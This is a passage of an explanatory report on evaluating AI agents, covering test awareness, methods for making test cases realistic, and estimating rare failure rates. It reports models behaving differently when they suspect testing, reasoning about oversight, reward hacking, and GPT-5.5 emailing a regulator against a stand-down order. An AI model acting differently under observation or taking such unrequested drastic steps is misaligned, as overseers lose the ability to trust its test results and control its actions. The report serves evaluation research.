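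There is good evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour in other settings. The same paper cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. In Williams and colleagues' scheming tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning rated the influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at an average of 50.5 out of 100, compared with 0.08 in real conversations.

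It is hard to predict whether a model that suspects it is being tested will behave better or worse. It may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026, *EvalDetectBench*). *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more and more about oversight during part of its training, yet in many tests it misbehaved at least as often as before. A developer therefore can't use a measured rate of awareness to correct a measured rate of misbehaviour.

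A model's awareness of being tested makes good results less convincing. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A failure is more informative, since it shows that the model is at least capable of the behaviour. However, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that a test still represents real use if real tasks would make the model equally suspicious.

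Measurements of awareness depend on the method. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a varied collection of 746 records and found less complete separation, with AUC scores between 0.76 and 0.89 (0.5 is chance). The wording of the question and the model that had written the replies in the real conversations both affected the results. Every judge found the replies by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike.

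Williams and colleagues avoided that problem by using GPT-5.2 to write the replies in all the material they compared. GPT-5.2 was therefore continuing its own conversations, whereas in a forecast before release, a new model continues an old model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that the old model's style remained detectable even after they regenerated up to nine of the last messages. A new model might notice that the earlier replies aren't its own, so the 5.1% figure may not apply to it.

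### Making written cases look like real use

Researchers have tried to give written tests some of the realism of replayed sessions. *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays a realistic agent session and adds the test request at the end. A shop could do the same with an ordinary conversation about delivery times that ends with the customer demanding a refund the policy forbids. Ivanov and Africa report that their tests were much harder to distinguish from real use than common benchmarks, and could come close to real conversations. They recommend that developers publish a measure of realism alongside the results of any such test. The final request is still invented, so the failure rate shows how the agent responds to that request but not how often customers would make it.

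Another way to make tests more realistic is to give the test writer real material. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied Petri's auditor with real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They measured realism by showing a model one test record and one real record and asking which was more realistic. The model chose the test record 4.6% of the time without this material and 32.8% with it, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so at least for that behaviour, the unrealistic tests seem to have produced much the same result as the more realistic ones.

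*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* scores each prompt for realism by examining a model's internal activity, then rewords the prompt to look more like real use without changing its meaning. On 371 role-playing prompts, this raised the average realism score by 30%.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spend extra computing power on every turn of a Petri audit. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the model under test criticises each one twice, the auditor revises it, and the copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. This goes further than Petri's own realism filter, but the tests remained easy to recognise:

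| Model under test | Test judged more realistic, ordinary Petri | Test judged more realistic, with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. The revisions also changed the scenarios, so the rises don't necessarily show that the three models had been hiding their faults. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to, a combination that never occurred in the more realistic audits. The revised audits also strayed further from the situation the researchers had asked for, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned the purpose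 of the test in only about 9% of cases.

Extra realism isn't always the best use of computing power. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount on longer audits with many branches, they found more worrying behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. A developer searching for failures may prefer the longer audits, while one who suspects that the agent behaves well only in tests has more reason to prioritise realism.

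### Why rare failures still need written cases

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The developer would need to simulate 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. It recommends adversarial tests for rarer dangers, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra still includes results on challenging requests taken from real use.

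Most companies reach the limit much sooner. If the lamp shop has 3,000 refund conversations a month and the agent makes a $4,417 mistake in one in 10,000, a simulation of one month's conversations has about a 26% chance of showing it. Old conversations also don't cover things that customers couldn't do before. If the new agent can change delivery addresses, the shop has to write cases in which someone tries to redirect another customer's parcel.

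Written cases and real logs can work together when the shop knows what triggers a failure. Suppose a search of the logs finds that one conversation in 2,000 mentions both an order number and an amount of money, and the agent confuses the two in 4% of runs on written cases of this kind. The expected rate is

1/2,000 × 4% = 1 in 50,000 conversations.

The shop would wait about 17 months, on average, for one real example, but a few hundred test runs can give a rough estimate of the 4%. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations use a related method, sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. The shop's estimate could be wrong because real customers may phrase the same request in ways that confuse the agent more or less often than the written cases do. It also covers only the trigger the shop already knows about.

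The average failure rate may matter less when some failures are much more expensive than others. One refund of 4,417 dollars costs the shop about as much as 110 unnecessary refunds of 40 dollars. For failures that expensive, the shop needs to know whether the agent can be made to fail at all, and a case written to provoke the mistake tests this directly.
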